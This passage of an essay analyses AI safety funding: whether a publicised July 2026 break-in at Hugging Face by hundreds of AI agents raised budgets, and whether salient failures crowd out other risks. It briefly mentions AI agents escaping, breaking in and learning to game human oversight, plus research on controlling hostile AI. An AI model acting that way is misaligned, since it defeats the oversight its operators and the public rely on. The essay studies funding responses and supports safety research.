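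Mowshowitz also warns about proposals whose value is easy for any funder to see. The best of these have probably been funded already, so those still seeking money may be ones that other funders have rejected. He advises donors to support people whose work they know personally, even if that work is hard to explain to others. This could make funders copy each other less, but it also favours applicants who come to mind easily because the donor has met them.

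His account covers one person's experience, and he does not say how often his shortcuts led to bad decisions. Heuristics can be a good use of limited time, but grantmakers will have less time per dollar if funding grows faster than staff. If annual funding rose from 300 million dollars to a billion and the number of grantmakers stayed at 45, each would handle about 22 million dollars a year instead of 7 million, with less than a third as much time for each dollar.

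### Did money follow the incidents of July 2026?

If memorable failures increase safety budgets, spending should have grown after the break-in at Hugging Face became public in July 2026. The table lists some of the main commitments and plans from before and after that date.

| Date | Commitment or plan | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's call for proposals | 21 areas of technical safety research |
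| October 2025 | OpenAI's foundation: 25 billion dollars, no deadline | Health and "AI resilience" |
| March 2026 | Hazell's forecast: over a billion dollars a year soon | AI safety in general |
| June 2026 | Draft bill: 100 million dollars a year | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| **July 2026** | **Break-in at Hugging Face becomes public** | |
| 24 August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab: grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits | Safety of models that anyone can download |
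| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind: up to 2 million dollars to develop an idea, up to 20 million to build an organisation | New groups working on technical safety |
| By October 2026 | Donations to political committees that favour AI safety | Congressional elections in November |

New commitments followed the incidents, but each has another plausible explanation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) links the grants to the company's recent release of two downloadable models. The suggested topics include safeguards that survive later changes to a model, filters for dangerous training data, and AI systems that learn to game human oversight. Only the last resembles what happened at Hugging Face.

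Project Tailwind is the largest new programme in the table. The blog Astral Codex Ten announced it in the same post as the agreement between heads of AI companies to slow the pace of development. Coefficient Giving offers more than 20 million dollars to teams with a strong record. But four months before the break-in, Hazell had predicted a rapid increase in grants, so the funder may already have planned a programme of this kind.

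The timing is weak evidence that the incidents increased funding. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 90% chance of such a programme by the autumn if the incidents increased funding, and a 70% chance if they did not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so by Bayes' rule someone who started with even odds that the incidents had mattered should move to about 56%. The ratio will be close to 1 for any programme that was expected anyway.

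Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that committees supporting AI safety had become a major source of campaign money by mid-October. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes AI regulation and started with more than 100 million dollars, received no new donations in the previous quarter. Donors usually give more as an election approaches, which could explain the growth in pro-safety money but not the lack of donations to Leading the Future. The incidents may have made opposition to regulation less attractive, or the committee's donors may have thought it already had enough money.

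Money from AI companies' shares is another possible cause. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, and some of them to spend their money on AI policy. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure covers all charitable causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

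Because these gifts depend on share prices, a serious AI incident could reduce safety budgets. Suppose an employee plans to give away shares worth $100 million. If an incident lowers the share price by 40%, the gift shrinks to $60 million, even if the employee is now more worried about AI. If the incident delays the company's stock market listing, the gift may not arrive that year.

Rising AI capabilities could also have led to both more incidents and more safety funding, just as they could have raised experts' estimates even if the break-in had never happened.

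Public attention to AI grew. In a later post, Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Mowshowitz thinks attention grew faster after the break-in but reached its tipping point with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the incidents even on public attention.

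Comparing a funder's safety grants with its other grants would help to separate the effect of its wealth from the effects of AI incidents and rising capabilities. Suppose a foundation raises its health spending by 40 percent, from 500 million dollars to 700 million, because its shares have gained value. The same growth would take its safety spending from 200 million to 280 million. If safety spending rises to 300 million instead, greater wealth would explain 80 million of the increase, and the incidents and rising capabilities would have to explain the other 20 million.

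The topics of the grants could then help separate the effect of the incidents from that of rising capabilities. If the incidents mattered, money for containing AI agents should grow faster than money for other technical research. The announcements by mid-October aren't enough for either comparison, because they give maximum grants and plans, not the sums funders have paid. Many grants also take months to approve, so an effect of the incidents might not appear until 2027.

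### Do dramatic risks take money from present harms?

Critics complain that fear of extinction diverts money from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. The Zurich experiments did not find that this fear made individuals less concerned about existing harms, but people who worry about both problems may still choose to fund only one.

The complaint assumes that money for existential risk would otherwise have gone to AI's present harms. This seems doubtful for many donors. Someone who supports AI safety to prevent extinction might otherwise give to pandemic preparedness or global health. A government institute with a fixed budget is more likely to fund work on existential risk at the expense of work on present harms.

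The largest donors in AI also pay for work other than preventing catastrophe. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was worried about AI's effect on ordinary people's incomes. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million to using AI for vaccines, health workers and farmers. But neither project deals with discrimination or misinformation, so the critics could still be right about those harms.

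Some safety work reduces both kinds of risk. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. The largest group, 31 papers, was about training AI systems with human feedback. Some of these methods also make today's chatbots less likely to offend their users.

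The June draft bill is an example of the opposite effect, in which worries about present harms hindered funding to address future ones. The bill would have provided federal safety rules and funding in exchange for overriding some state laws on AI development for three years, possibly including laws that protect children. According to Leicht, prominent AI-safety groups rejected it, partly because they had allied with child-safety groups and labour unions that opposed such a trade. Leicht favoured the draft but admits it would probably have failed anyway.

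### Do visible failures take money from unfamiliar risks?

The second complaint is that funders prepare for the last failure and neglect those without a precedent. The record of coronavirus research before 2020 fits this pattern, and so does the difference in news coverage between eruptions and food shortages. For AI, the papers that Delaney and colleagues collected between January 2022 and July 2024 show what companies worked on before the recent incidents:

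| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 |
| Making models more robust | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Small demonstrations of deceptive AI | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be hostile | 0 |
| Four other areas | 10 |

Hundreds of AI agents worked together in the break-in at Hugging Face. The companies had published nothing in either of the two areas most closely related to it, and research priorities based on familiar problems would not have covered it.

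Availability may not be the reason. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial interest in some safety research, since human feedback also makes a chatbot more useful to customers. The count of papers excludes unpublished work and puts each paper in only one category. It also ends two years before the break-in, and the companies may have filled the gaps by then.

The incidents may therefore have drawn attention to a subject that deserved more. They could still take money from other subjects if the budget is fixed. Suppose a funder divides 100 million dollars among three routes to catastrophe in proportion to the share of risk it assigns to each. After a well-publicised escape, the funder doubles the weight it gives that route, which leaves less money for the other two.

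| Route | Before | After, same budget | After, budget of 130 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents escape | 30 million | 46 million | 60 million |
| People misuse AI | 30 million | 23 million | 30 million |
| People gradually lose control | 40 million | 31 million | 40 million |

If the budget stays the same, the other two routes lose almost a quarter of their money, even though nobody has learned anything new about them. They lose nothing if the budget grows by 30%. A large inflow of money from AI shares could therefore prevent crowding out, provided there are organisations able to spend it. Leicht thinks there are too few such organisations in American AI policy, and fears that new donors will either give too much to the handful that exist or not give at all.

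Doubling the weight would be right if the escape had shown that this route was twice as dangerous. The table shows only the loss that results when the funder doubles it in response to the publicity.

### Procedures that could reduce these errors

Funders can decide what to support before the next failure makes the news. In its 2025 call for research, Open Philanthropy described 21 areas in detail. It used a star to mark its favourites and a dagger to mark areas where it would hold proposals to a high standard. A failure during the application period would then have had less influence on which areas it preferred. But a list written in advance preserves any bias the funder had when writing it.

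Epidemic research suggests that a list of research priorities has little effect without funding. The World Health Organization named SARS and the related disease MERS as research priorities in 2017 and 2018. According to *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, research on them did not grow relative to research on other diseases. Open Philanthropy's list differed because Open Philanthropy also funded the research.

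A funder can also spread its reaction over several years. In the three-route example, the funder could use the average weight from the past five years instead of the latest one. After one year at the doubled weight, money for preventing escapes would rise from 30 million to 34 million dollars instead of 46 million. It would keep rising if the funder kept the higher weight, but would soon fall back if the alarm passed. But the funder would also respond slowly to a failure that did reveal a greater danger.

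Delaney and colleagues recommend that funders look for neglected subjects by studying what others already fund. They name three areas that they expect companies to keep neglecting: demonstrations of deceptive AI, risks from interacting AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. They also warn that a subject with few papers is not necessarily promising, because researchers may have avoided it for good reasons.

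The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is willing to accept failure, so it does not reject unusual projects merely because they will probably fail. But this willingness also makes mistakes hard to detect. Suppose a fund pays for 100 projects at a million dollars each, and a success is worth 100 million. If each project has a 2% chance of success, the average grant returns twice its cost, and the fund has an 87% chance of at least one success. If exciting proposals have misled the fund and the true chance is 0.5%, the average grant returns only half its cost, but the fund still has a 39% chance of at least one success. A single success would therefore be weak evidence that the fund had judged its grants well.

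Grantmakers get faster feedback from forecasts about nearer results. They can write down the probability that a project will hire its team or publish its first results within a year, then check their calibration after a few dozen grants. The short training used in forecasting tournaments could help them make these forecasts. But accurate forecasts of whether a project will publish on time do not show that its research makes AI safer.

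With more grantmakers, each application would get more attention, which would address the shortage of time that Favaloro and Mowshowitz describe. Adding grantmakers would do less to correct an error that they all share. Asking them to score applications before discussing them would at least help to prevent a cascade.

Funders could test whether recent failures influence their decisions. They could give assessors the same applications but add a paragraph about the Hugging Face break-in to half the copies, chosen at random. The assessors would all know about the break-in already, so any difference in average scores beyond chance would come from the reminder. Funders would need roughly 400 scores in each group to detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is about how much recall affects estimates of deaths. Several funders might have to pool their applications to get that many.
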